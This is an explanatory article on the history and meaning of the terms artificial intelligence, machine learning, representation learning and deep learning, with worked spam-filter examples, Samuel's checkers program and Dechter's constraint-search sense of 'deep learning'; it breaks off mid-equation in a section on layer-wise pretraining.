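# Artificial intelligence, machine learning, representation learning and deep learning: where the terms came from and why they are used interchangeably

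## What the four terms mean and how they are usually nested

Artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning, representation learning and deep learning are overlapping parts of computer science, and AI is the broadest. It is the field that aims to make machines do things people would call intelligent in a person, and the term is also used for any system said to come from that field. Machine learning covers methods by which a program improves at a task through data or experience. In representation learning, the system also learns which aspects of the data to use. Deep learning does this in several successive levels, almost always with a many-layered neural network.

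Textbooks usually draw the four terms as nested circles. In everyday use, people often swap one term for another, and may call a chatbot "AI" in one sentence and "machine learning" in the next. Researchers coined the terms decades apart and for different purposes, and the diagram came after all four terms.

Spam filtering makes the differences easy to see, because the task of deciding whether a message is junk stays the same while the method changes.

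### One spam filter, built four ways

The simplest way to filter spam is to write down what it looks like. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested the 58 patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000's anti-spam filter, which they presumed somebody had written by hand. One pattern flags any message whose body contains ",000", "!!" and "$" together. The test used 1,099 messages from one researcher's mailbox, 481 of them spam. A version of the patterns that ignored capitalization caught 53% of the spam, or about 255 messages, and 95% of what it flagged was spam, so it blocked about 13 legitimate messages. The original, case-sensitive patterns caught 39% of the spam.

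This filter does not learn, so it improves only when somebody edits its list. It is AI in the symbolic sense, meaning that people supply the knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and the program applies them, though 58 keyword patterns are a minimal example. A fuller one would be a knowledge base, a large store of facts together with a program that draws inferences from them. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing filter rules by hand. Graham (2002) recalled in *A Plan for Spam* that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in a test collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time Graham made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate messages. Graham also asked how much of the job could be automated "short of AI", and so apparently would not have called any simple filter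 AI.

The second filter leaves a person to decide what to look at, and uses data to decide how much each thing should count. Whatever the program measures about a message is a feature. In an early filter of this type from 1998, as Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues (2024), in *Searching Personal Collections*, describe it, Sahami and colleagues used words, phrases such as "Free money", heavy use of exclamation marks and the domain of the sender. Simeone (2018), in *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems*, sets up the same task with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Each feature gets a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the feature counts and in which direction. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of spam:

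p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, positive scores point towards spam and negative ones away from it.

Training finds the weights from examples that people have already labelled. Suppose there are three features: the number of times "free" occurs, the number of exclamation marks, and whether the sender is in the address book (1 for yes, 0 for no). All three weights start at zero, so every message gets a spam probability of 0.5. The first example is a spam message with two "free"s, three exclamation marks and an unknown sender. The standard update multiplies each feature's value by the error (here 1 − 0.5) and by a small step size, say 0.1, then adds the result to that feature's weight. The weights become 0.10, 0.15 and 0, and the same message now scores 0.65, a probability of about 0.66. The second example is a legitimate message from a friend, with one exclamation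 mark and no "free". It lowers the second weight to about 0.10 and the third to about −0.05. After some thousands of messages the weights settle, without anyone having set them by hand.

Such a program can pick up signs that no rule-writer would think of. When Graham gave up on rules and let a program compute a spam probability for every word, "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, turned out to be as good an indicator as any pornographic term. But the choice of features still matters a great deal. Sahami's filter, going by the results that Androutsopoulos and colleagues reprint, caught 94.3% of spam using single words alone, and 98.3% once the researchers had added phrases and non-textual features that they made up by hand. (Spam made up 88% of that collection. On a year of one user's mail, where it was about 20%, the full set of features caught 80%.)

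Features "chosen by a person" can be generated by a general rule rather than picked one by one. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010) describes a logistic-regression filter for web pages whose features are all the overlapping runs of four characters, so that "xyzzy" yields "xyzz" and "yzzy". Nobody selected particular phrases such as "free money", but a person fixed the rule in advance and training could not change it, so the filter counts as machine learning but not representation learning.

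A representation is the form in which data reach the part of a system that makes the decision. In the filter with three features, the representation is a row of three numbers designed by a person. The third filter learns its representation with a small neural network called an autoencoder. A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit works roughly like logistic regression. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a curve. A layer is a group of units that work in parallel on the same inputs.

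Suppose the filter records which of 5,000 common words appear in a message. A layer of 100 units turns those 5,000 numbers into 100, and a second set of weights tries to rebuild the 5,000 from the 100. *SMS Spam Filtering using Probabilistic Topic Modelling and Stacked Denoising Autoencoder* (2016) gives the two steps as

y = S(Wx + a) and z = S(W′y + b)

where x is the input, y the new representation, z the attempted reconstruction and S the same curve as before. W holds the weights, W′ is the same table of weights turned on its side, and a and b are adjustable constants. Training reduces the difference between x and z. It needs no labels, so any pile of old mail will do. A hundred numbers cannot store 5,000 unrelated facts, and the weights therefore come to exploit regularities, for instance that "mortgage", "refinance" and "rates" tend to turn up together. Once that is done the programmer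 discards the rebuilding half and gives the 100 numbers to a logistic regression, which trains on labelled messages as in the second filter.

How much a learned representation helps depends on the classifier that uses it. *Training Stacked Denoising Autoencoders for Representation Learning* (2021) reports a test of the same arrangement on images of handwritten digits, with one layer of 1,000 units. The learned features always improved the accuracy of logistic regression and of another classifier limited to straight boundaries, but made little difference to a classifier that could already draw curved ones. The layer was wider than its input of 784 pixels, so a learned representation need not be compressed. A layer that wide could in principle just copy its input. To prevent this, the programmer damages the input slightly and trains the network to restore the clean version, which is the "denoising"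 in both titles.

The SMS filter is a stack of autoencoders trained one layer at a time, with the output of each becoming the input of the next. The added layers turn representation learning into deep learning, although there is no agreed number of layers at which "deep" begins.

The fourth filter is also deep, but it starts from raw text, with no word list. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, treated text as a raw signal made of a sequence of characters, much as other researchers had treated sound or the pixels of an image. A convolutional network slides small detectors along its input. In a spam filter built this way, units in the first layer might come to respond to short strings such as "fr33" or "$$$", and units in later layers to combinations of those strings, up to something like the phrasing of a sales pitch. The last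 layer is still, in effect, a logistic regression, but as Simeone explains, the earlier layers compute the features it uses, and training adjusts the weights of all the layers at once. The network learns features that help tell spam from other mail, whereas the autoencoder learned features that help rebuild messages. People still make choices, such as the set of characters, the number of layers and the training examples, but they don't have to describe what spam looks like.

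### The nested diagram

The four terms are usually drawn as nested ovals, each wholly inside the next. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) shows all four, with one example in each region. The outermost oval is AI, with knowledge bases as the example, and the hand-written filter belongs there too. The next is machine learning, with logistic regression, followed by representation learning, with shallow autoencoders. Deep learning is at the centre, with the multilayer perceptron, a plain many-layered network. Many versions leave out representation learning and show three ovals.

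Read literally, the drawing means that every deep-learning system is also a representation-learning system, a machine-learning system and an AI system, though some methods fit this scheme badly. A wider name can therefore replace a narrower one, but the reverse isn't always true. Calling the fourth filter "AI" is correct but rather uninformative, whereas calling the Outlook patterns "machine learning" is a mistake. Much of the loose usage is harmless because the speaker has only picked a wider name than necessary.

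In *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics*, Vu-Quoc and Humer (2023) discuss a physics review that refers to "machine learning (ML) and artificial intelligence (AI)" as a field of research. They point out that a beginner will wonder whether these are two fields or one field with two names, and, if one contains the other, why the writer needs both terms. Because the review dealt mainly with neural networks and one other learning method, they recommend writing "machine learning" and leaving out AI.

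### Three questions about a term's origin

The drawing has no dates, and its order is a poor guide to history. People who ask where a term came from are also likely to confuse three questions: who first printed it, who first defined it in today's sense, and who made it common. In a 2018 TED talk quoted by Vu-Quoc and Humer, the speaker treated the name, the method and the recent enthusiasm as one event, saying that about ten years earlier "the grand AI discovery was made by three North American scientists", and that it is known as deep learning. Vu-Quoc and Humer connect the remark with 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published an efficient way to train many-layered networks. But the computer scientist Rina Dechter had already printed the words "deep learning" in 1986, in work on a different problem. Vu-Quoc and Humer date the present enthusiasm only to 2012, when a deep network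 cut the best error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from 26% to 16%.

Establishing who first printed a term requires a dated document, and the answer is always provisional because an earlier document may turn up. Second-hand dates are risky. Vu-Quoc and Humer reproduce a press article that dates the proposal that introduced "artificial intelligence" to 1956. The proposal was written in 1955 to request funding for a meeting in the summer of 1956.

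To establish who first defined a term in today's sense, someone has to compare what early writers meant with what people mean now. Searching for the words is not enough. The term "deep learning" appeared in 1986 without the method it now names, and Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had already published a way to train networks of many layers in 1965 without using the term. Because today's sense is itself somewhat disputed, careful readers can reach different answers from the same texts.

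A term becomes common through the habits of thousands of people, most of whom never saw the paper where it first appeared. The useful evidence is publication counts, the names that conferences and journals adopted, and what participants remember about why they preferred one label to another. The first printed use is very weak evidence of how a term spread, because twenty years can pass before anyone else uses the phrase.

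The main dates are:

- 1955: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon propose a summer study of "artificial intelligence".
- 1959: Arthur Samuel publishes "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers".
- 1980: Carnegie Mellon University hosts the first machine learning workshop.
- 1986: Rina Dechter uses the phrase "deep learning"; David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish "Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors".
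- 2006 to 2007: Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh publish their method for training deep networks layer by layer; researchers hold a deep learning workshop alongside the NIPS conference.
- 2012: A deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wins the ImageNet contest.
- 2013: Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent publish "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives".
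- 2016: Goodfellow and colleagues publish *Deep Learning*.

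## First uses in print of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning"

The phrase "artificial intelligence" has an unusually clear origin, a 17-page typescript dated 31 August 1955. The origin of "machine learning" is less clear. Other people had used the term in print more than six years before July 1959, when Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whom many accounts credit with it, published a paper on a checkers program. The definition of machine learning often attributed to him is not in that paper.

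### The Dartmouth proposal

Early in 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar of about ten people. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who was at Bell Telephone Laboratories, joined him in the written proposal. The typescript is dated 31 August, and according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, they submitted it on 2 September.

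McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, start from a conjecture. They suppose that people can describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so exactly that a machine could simulate it. Learning is the only feature of intelligence that the conjecture names. The proposers then list what they want machines to do: use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. Seven topics follow:

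- **Automatic computers.** The computers of 1955 may be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the bigger obstacle is that nobody can write programs that make full use of them.
- **Language.** Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture.
- **Neuron nets.** The problem is how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
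- **The size of a calculation.** Trying every possible answer to a well-defined problem is inefficient, and researchers need a way to measure efficiency.
- **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself, and some schemes for this already exist.
- **Abstractions.** Researchers should classify the kinds of abstraction and look for ways in which machines could form them from sensory and other data.
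- **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

Neuron nets and self-improvement would count as machine learning today, and forming abstractions from sensory data is close to what people now call representation learning. The language topic, with its rules for manipulating words, points most clearly towards symbolic AI. The short biographies also describe work on learning and neural nets. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets, Rochester had simulated nerve nets on a computer, and Shannon had worked on the design of machines that learn. The phrase "machine learning" does not appear in the statement of the proposal or in the biographies, although the subject comes up throughout both. As a funding request, the proposal shows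 only what four people hoped to study, not what the field went on to do.

Later in the typescript, the proposers define the artificial intelligence problem, for their purposes, as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved like that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Artificial Intelligence*, still describes the discipline in nearly the same words, as the attempt to make machines "behave in ways that would be called intelligent". The definition does not limit the method, so hand-written rules and a trained network can both qualify. What counts as artificial intelligence also depends on who is judging the behaviour, and people's judgements change.

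### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel wrote checkers programs in his spare time. The first ran on an IBM computer in 1952, and a version that learned was working in 1955. He demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956, some months before the Dartmouth meeting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Machine Learning Explained* that IBM had to run each new machine for many hours to catch early faults before shipping it, and that Samuel's job let him use those hours for his programs.

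Samuel (1959), *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, made the work famous. Samuel first describes a program that plays without learning. Searching a whole game would require considering about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program looks only a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the machine. The score is a weighted sum of several measures of the board, like the score in the logistic-regression spam filter.

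Samuel then added two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program saves the positions that come up in play, each with the score it computed by looking ahead. Suppose the program always looks three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. If a position at the end of that search is already in memory, its stored score reflects three further moves, so the new score reflects six. The program saves the new score too, and a later score that uses it can reflect nine. Brooks points out that programmers now call this memoization, a standard way to speed up a program by storing results.

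Samuel had the program reduce a score slightly each time it passed the score back one move, so that a near win was worth more than a distant one. Without this, even a program that had memorized every position with two kings against one could not have distinguished a move that made progress from one that wasted time, because almost all of those positions lead to a win. The program also gave each stored position an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position, and it deleted positions that grew too old. By 1959 the memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it "a rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that improving its middle game significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions.

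In the second method, generalization learning, the program adjusts the weights in its scoring formula instead of storing positions. Samuel supplied 38 measures of the board, and the program used 16 at a time. During practice it played both sides. One side, which Samuel named Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring formula. If Alpha lost a certain number of games, usually three, the program set its leading weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end.

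No teacher marked the individual moves, so Samuel used the look-ahead instead, since a score based on looking several moves ahead is more trustworthy than one based on the board alone. The program recorded its score for the current board and, at its next turn, compared it with a new score from looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier score had been too low, so the measures that had counted in the machine's favour should have had more weight and the others less.

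One weight update might go as follows. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is from Samuel's first series of tests.) A board scored +10, and at the next turn looking ahead gives +18, so delta is +8. No pieces have changed hands. One measure, say control of the centre, had contributed positively to the +10. For each measure the program keeps a correlation C between −1 and 1, which records how consistently the sign of the measure's contribution has matched the sign of delta. It updates C by the rule

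C_new = C_old + (s − C_old) / N

where s is +1 if the two signs match and −1 if they don't. N is 16 for a fairly new measure and never goes above 256. Here the signs match. If C was 0.20, it becomes 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25.

The program then turns correlations into weights. The measure with the highest correlation gets a fixed maximum weight, say 64. For any other measure, the program divides the highest correlation by that measure's own, rounds the result down to a whole number n, and divides the maximum weight by 2^n. Suppose the highest correlation is 0.80 and has not changed, because its measure was zero on this board. Before the update, control of the centre had a correlation C of 0.20, so the ratio was 0.80/0.20 = 4 and the weight was 64/2^4 = 4. The update raised C to 0.25, so the ratio fell to 3.2, which rounds down to 3, and a single move doubled the weight to 64/2^3 = 8. If the signs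 had not matched, C would have dropped to 0.125 and the weight to 1.

Unlike the spam filter, which measured its error against labels people had supplied, Samuel's program measured its error against its own later estimate. Such a program could base its estimates on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and reduce its error to zero while learning nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by permanently fixing the weight for having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if the sign of this weight were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

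The program could also swap measures. After each move, it put a mark against the active measure with the lowest correlation. After eight marks, that measure moved to the bottom of the reserve list and the one at the top replaced it. But the program chose only from Samuel's list, so in today's terms it did machine learning without representation learning. Samuel wanted the program to generate its own measures, but wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do it.

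### What the tests showed

In the first test series Alpha won 16 of 28 games, but its record was a poor measure of how well it played, because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements. Alpha won six of games 8 to 14 while still playing rather badly. Some fairly good amateurs who played the machine during games 15 to 21 agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven games, although this was when the program's play began to earn the description "a better-than-average player".

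The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different measures held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel made several changes, including replacing measures less often, and ran a second series. Alpha then won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. The weights were much steadier, although a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula for part of the time. After 28 games the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending for which the rote-learning version's memory was far better suited.

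In the abstract, Samuel goes further and claims that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. The time is plausible, since 28 games averaging 68 moves come to about 1,900 moves, and 8 to 10 hours would allow 15 to 19 seconds for each, compared with Samuel's usual limit of about 30. The evidence for the comparison with the programmer is weaker, mainly the opinions of amateur opponents. Samuel also warns that the series was too short to prove that the learning was stable or that the final weights were the best possible.

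### A term without a definition

Samuel uses "machine learning" in the title and throughout the paper, referring to "the problem of machine learning" and to some years of spare time spent on "the subject of machine learning". He does not present the term as new or use it to define a field. He comes closest to defining it in the opening sentence, which describes the work as programming a computer to behave in a way that, "if done by human beings or animals", people would describe as learning. The Dartmouth working definition has the same form. Both take a word that people already apply to themselves and extend it to any machine whose behaviour fits it. They differ mainly in the word they borrow, and most people think of learning as a part of intelligence, which helps explain why the terms came to overlap.

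A quarter of a century later, in a 1983 talk, Samuel still described the aim as getting machines to show behaviour that, in humans, "would be assumed to involve the use of intelligence". Koza and Poli quote the talk in *Genetic Programming* and present this as the main goal of both machine learning and artificial intelligence.

Samuel is usually credited with defining machine learning as a field that gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". The website Fermat's Library quotes this as Samuel's own words from 1959, in notes attached to a copy of his paper from that year, but the sentence is not in the paper. The nearest passage is in the introduction, where Samuel complains that programmers must specify methods "in minute and exact detail" and hopes that computers which learn from experience will eventually remove the need for much of that work.

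The wording seems to have reached its present form through work on genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs by selection and recombination, and particularly through the computer scientist John Koza. By 1994 a question was circulating in that literature, loosely attributed to Samuel "in the 1950s": "How can computers learn to solve problems without being explicitly programmed?" In 1996 Koza and colleagues, in a paper on the automated design of analog electrical circuits, linked the question to Samuel's 1959 paper but marked it as a paraphrase. Koza's 2004 tutorial slides put it in quotation marks above the words "Attributed to Arthur Samuel (1959)". Someone then turned the question into a statement and used it to define machine learning, and the words "without being explicitly programmed" now appear in US law.

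The phrase may have been Koza's own, or Samuel may have said something similar in a talk, but neither possibility makes it a quotation from 1959. The publisher's description of Koza's *Genetic Programming* uses "without being explicitly programmed" for Koza's goal and does not mention Samuel, though the description is undated and could have been written after the book. If Koza had heard about a remark of Samuel's by word of mouth, "attributed" would be a reasonable word for it.

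The sentence is a fair summary of what Samuel hoped for but a poor description of what he built. The routines listed in the paper's appendix total about 6,800 instructions, only 650 of them for generalization learning. Samuel explicitly programmed the rules, the search, the value of a king and all 38 measures, and left the program to find the weights and choose among the measures. He also accepted that his approach would need "reprogramming for each new application".

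### "Machine learning" before 1959

Samuel did not coin the phrase "machine learning", though Brooks writes that his paper was the first to use it. Brooks adds that earlier work had concerned models of learning machines and that Samuel's concept was more general. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, gives two printed uses that predate Samuel's paper, both from 1953. One is in a paper by Floyd Steele in the proceedings of a computer conference held in Los Angeles that February. The other is in *Automatic Digital Calculators*, a textbook by Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London.

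The ideas go back a little further. Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with a section headed "Learning Machines". Turing had proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He reckoned that about sixty people would need fifty years to write out by hand a program that could play it well, and thought that a quicker method was desirable. His suggestion was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. Samuel would later make the same argument from the cost of programming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Turing's paper as evidence that the field was at work before it had a name. (The same entry dates the name to the 1956 meeting, a year too late.)

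A fairly direct line leads from Turing to the Booths. Mendon-Plasek found in letters from the time that the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes introduced Turing's paper to Anthony Oettinger, an American graduate visiting Cambridge, in the autumn of 1951. The next year Oettinger published "Programming a Digital Computer to Learn", which described two programs for the university's EDSAC computer. The first went "shopping" in simulated shops and recorded which shop stocked which article. Oettinger argued that it would pass an imitation game in which the only question was where to find a given article. The second program answered one number with another, and a person then entered a third to show approval or disapproval. Random fluctuations let it try new answers, and old habits slowly faded.

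The Booths appear to have taken both examples over without credit. The last chapter of their textbook covers machine learning after X-ray crystallography, translation and games, as another possible use of a computer. They distinguish two kinds of machine learning. The first resembles training a dog with rewards and punishments, and they thought a program that began by printing random digits could learn to print π this way. The second resembles teaching a partly educated child a definite task, and their example is the shopping program. Six years later, Samuel made a similar distinction between a randomly connected network that learns by reward and punishment and a highly organized program designed to learn one thing. Nothing in his footnotes indicates that he took it from the Booths, and the distinction may simply have been obvious to anybody who had tried to write such programs.

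The Booths used "machine learning" in their 1953 textbook, more than two years before McCarthy and colleagues wrote "artificial intelligence". They cared little for imitating people and considered intelligence "a matter of taste", since the word would mean different things to a dock labourer and a professor. Mendon-Plasek argues that this contradicts the modern view of machine learning as a subfield of AI and points to a separate tradition. He is clearly right about the name, because nobody in 1953 could have coined "machine learning" as the name for a part of something that had no name yet. It is less certain that the tradition was separate. The Booths' examples go back to Oettinger and so partly to Turing, who asked whether machines could think, and the people who wrote about learning in the mid-1950s repeatedly appeared under several labels.

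The clearest case is in the *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference* (1955), which include a "Session on Learning Machines" with four papers, three on recognizing patterns and one by Allen Newell on a chess machine. The conference was held in Los Angeles in March 1955, almost six months before the Dartmouth proposal. Two of the speakers, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, described a simulated network of 16 randomly connected units. They wanted the input 11110000 to push the network's output one way and 00001111 to push it the other. The program added one to every weight that had just helped to fire a unit if the output moved the right way, and subtracted one if it moved the wrong way. Some weights changed wrongly each time, but over a long run the network usually came to separate the two inputs, even when each digit had a one-in-four chance of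 being flipped.

Clark and Farley then froze the weights and presented all 256 possible inputs. The networks tended to sort them by which half contained more 1s, though with many mistakes, and a majority vote among three networks did better than the networks individually. They called their network a "self-organizing system". The conference organizers put it under "learning machines", and that August McCarthy and colleagues listed Farley and Clark's work on neuron nets under the "artificial intelligence problem". In 1959 Samuel cited Farley and Clark's first report on the same system as an example of the neural-net approach to "machine learning". One line of experiments had been given four descriptions in about five years, and none of the people involved seems to have seen the labels as competing.

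### How far a search for first uses can go

The 1953 texts show that Samuel was not the first to print "machine learning", but they do not prove that Steele or the Booths were. Mendon-Plasek offers the two texts only as early uses in connection with computers, and writes that the term was already becoming more common by 1953, so there may well be older ones. "Machine" and "learning" are also ordinary words that anyone might have put together without meaning a technical term. The Booths gave the phrase its own section and divided its subject into kinds, which is better evidence that they meant it as a term than the words alone would be.

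Digital searches can miss uses of a term when the scanned text contains errors. In the searchable text of one scanned copy of Samuel's paper, which made the term "machine learning" famous, poor character recognition has turned "machine-learning procedures" into "machinc-learning proceuures", so a search for the exact phrase would miss that passage. A search could easily miss an older and more obscure document altogether.

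Catalogues can also make a term look older than it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology holds a record for Kirsch (1954), *Experiments with a Computer Learning Routine*, dated 30 July 1954, thirteen months before the Dartmouth typescript. Its abstract reads "Seminar notes on Artificial Intelligence at the National Bureau of Standards". If Russell Kirsch wrote those words in 1954, the usual account of where "artificial intelligence" came from is wrong. But the institute updated the online record in 2017, and a cataloguer describing old notes on a computer that learns would naturally use the modern name. The notes themselves would have to contain the term to move its first use back from August 1955.

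## First uses in print of "representation learning" and "deep learning"

The term "deep learning" appeared in computer science in 1986, when it meant a thorough way of analysing failures in a search program that had no neural network. It took on its present meaning in 2006 and 2007, when a few research groups trained many-layered networks one layer at a time. No one person seems to have coined "representation learning". Researchers had long written of "learning representations", and around 2012 to 2013 they reversed the phrase and made it the name of a field.

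### Dechter's search program

Dechter (1986), in *Learning While Searching in Constraint-Satisfaction-Problems*, wanted to speed up programs that look for a solution by trial and error. A constraint-satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each of them may take, and rules about which values can go together. In a school timetable, for example, the variables are lessons, the values are time slots, and one rule is that no teacher can be in two rooms at once. The program fills in one variable at a time. When every value for the next variable breaks some rule, it has reached a dead end and goes back to change an earlier choice. It may then run into the same conflict repeatedly. Dechter proposed that the program work out the reason for each dead end and store it as a new rule. This is learning in roughly the sense of Samuel's rote learning, though his checkers program stored positions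 instead of reasons.

Deep and shallow learning differ in how carefully the program works out the reason for a dead end. Frost and Dechter's 1994 paper *Dead-end driven learning* explains this with a problem of five variables. The program has set X1 = a, X2 = b, X3 = b and X4 = c, and needs a value for X5, which can be x, y or z. X1 = a rules out x and y, and X2 = b and X4 = c each rule out z, so no value is left for X5. The value of X3 makes no difference.

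Storing all four choices as forbidden would be useless, because the search never returns to exactly that combination. But X1 = a and X2 = b are enough to block X5, and so are X1 = a and X4 = c. Both pairs are minimal conflict sets, meaning that neither would block X5 if one of its choices were removed. Deep learning records all the minimal sets and only those. Shallow learning may record a larger set, such as X1 = a, X2 = b and X4 = c. If the program then changes X4 to a, that record no longer applies, and the program reaches the same dead end at X5. Recording the pair X1 = a and X2 = b would have stopped it before it chose X3 or X4.

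Frost and Dechter compared several methods on 100 random problems with 25 variables, each with six possible values. They chose problems from the range where about half have a solution, because search tends to be hardest there.

| Method | Recorded in the example | Dead ends | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | nothing | 2,777 | 0.78 |
| Shallow, using only which variables share a rule | X1 = a, X2 = b, X3 = b, X4 = c | 2,833 | 2.07 |
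| Shallow, leaving out choices that rule out nothing | X1 = a, X2 = b, X4 = c | 2,932 | 2.18 |
| Jump-back (stops at the first sufficient set) | X1 = a, X2 = b | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Deep | X1 = a, X2 = b; and X1 = a, X4 = c | 832 | 78.28 |

Deep learning led to the fewest dead ends but took about 100 times as long as not learning at all. One dead end can have exponentially many minimal conflict sets, and the program has to find every one. Only jump-back learning saved time, so Frost and Dechter used it alone for the rest of their experiments.

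Dechter still uses "deep learning" in its old sense. A course slide in *General Search* (Dechter, 2026) defines it as "recording all and only minimal conflict sets" and has a link labelled "Deep learning pioneer".

The date of the phrase is a little less certain than the date of the idea. Later writers, above all the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, date the phrase to 1986. But the abstract of the 1986 paper mentions "several possible learning schemes" without calling any of them deep, and Frost and Dechter cite a 1990 article by Dechter for the distinction. Either date is well before 2006, so the difference matters little to the argument.

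### Other things called deep

Education researchers had drawn a similar contrast by 1976, when Ference Marton and Roger Säljö of the University of Gothenburg studied how students read. Some students looked for the meaning of a text and others tried to memorize its wording, which Marton and Säljö called deep-level and surface-level processing. Educators still use "deep learning" for study that aims at understanding. Dechter's sense is closer to theirs than to the modern machine learning sense, because hers and theirs are both about thoroughness. That doesn't mean one came from the other, since "deep" and "shallow" are an obvious pair of words for this contrast.

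Builders of expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement, also called their systems "deep" or "shallow". A shallow system might link a symptom directly to a fault, while a deep one would reason from a model of how the machine works. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* disputes the assumption that deep systems were better. It finds that the first generation of expert systems already used most of the so-called deep methods, and that the evidence supports only a general lack of knowledge as the cause of their failures. In symbolic AI, "deep" was already a disputed term of praise, and it did not refer to layers.

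The first use of "deep learning" in connection with neural networks is usually credited to Aizenberg, Aizenberg and Vandewalle (2000), in *Multi-Valued and Universal Binary Neurons*. The book's central idea is a more powerful neuron, and it has little to do with depth. A journal review, also titled *Multi-Valued and Universal Binary Neurons*, describes the book as an extension of the perceptron, an early neural network that can separate two classes only if a straight boundary can divide them.

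A standard example of the limitation is the task of outputting 1 if two inputs, each either 1 or −1, are equal and −1 if they differ. A perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. When the inputs are equal, the total is w1 + w2 or −(w1 + w2), and both can exceed the threshold only if it is below zero. When they differ, the total is w1 − w2 or −(w1 − w2), and both can stay below the threshold only if it is above zero. The threshold can't be both below and above zero, so no weights will work.

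The usual solution is to add a layer. Aizenberg and colleagues instead use complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so can be drawn as points on a plane. With weights i and 1, the four cases give 1 + i, −1 − i, −1 + i and 1 − i, one in each quarter of the plane. A single neuron can then solve the problem by outputting 1 in the upper right and lower left quarters and −1 in the other two. Whatever the book means by "deep learning", this technique is an odd precursor to a field defined by its many layers, because it lets one neuron replace a layer.

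### Training one layer at a time

Researchers had long wanted deeper networks but could not train them well. The standard training method, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed to it. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, recalls that by the late 1980s extra layers often seemed to bring no benefit. Researchers fully understood the reason only in 1991. At each layer, the calculation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. For the S-shaped curve in the spam filter, that slope is never more than 1/4. In a simple chain of units with weights of 1, a signal passing back through ten layers shrinks to at most (1/4)^10 of its original size, or about one millionth. The lowest layers therefore hardly change. Large weights can instead make the signal grow out of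 control.

In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh published "A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets", which started the approach now called layer-wise pretraining. The layers first learn one at a time from unlabelled examples, as in the SMS spam filter's stacked autoencoders, which come from the same line of work. The programmer then adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation, starting from the learned weights instead of random ones.

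Hinton's group built each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which visible units hold the data and hidden units encode them. The units switch on at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. The program encodes an example, uses the code to reconstruct the example, and encodes the reconstruction. It then changes the weight between a visible and a hidden unit by

Δw = ε (D − R)

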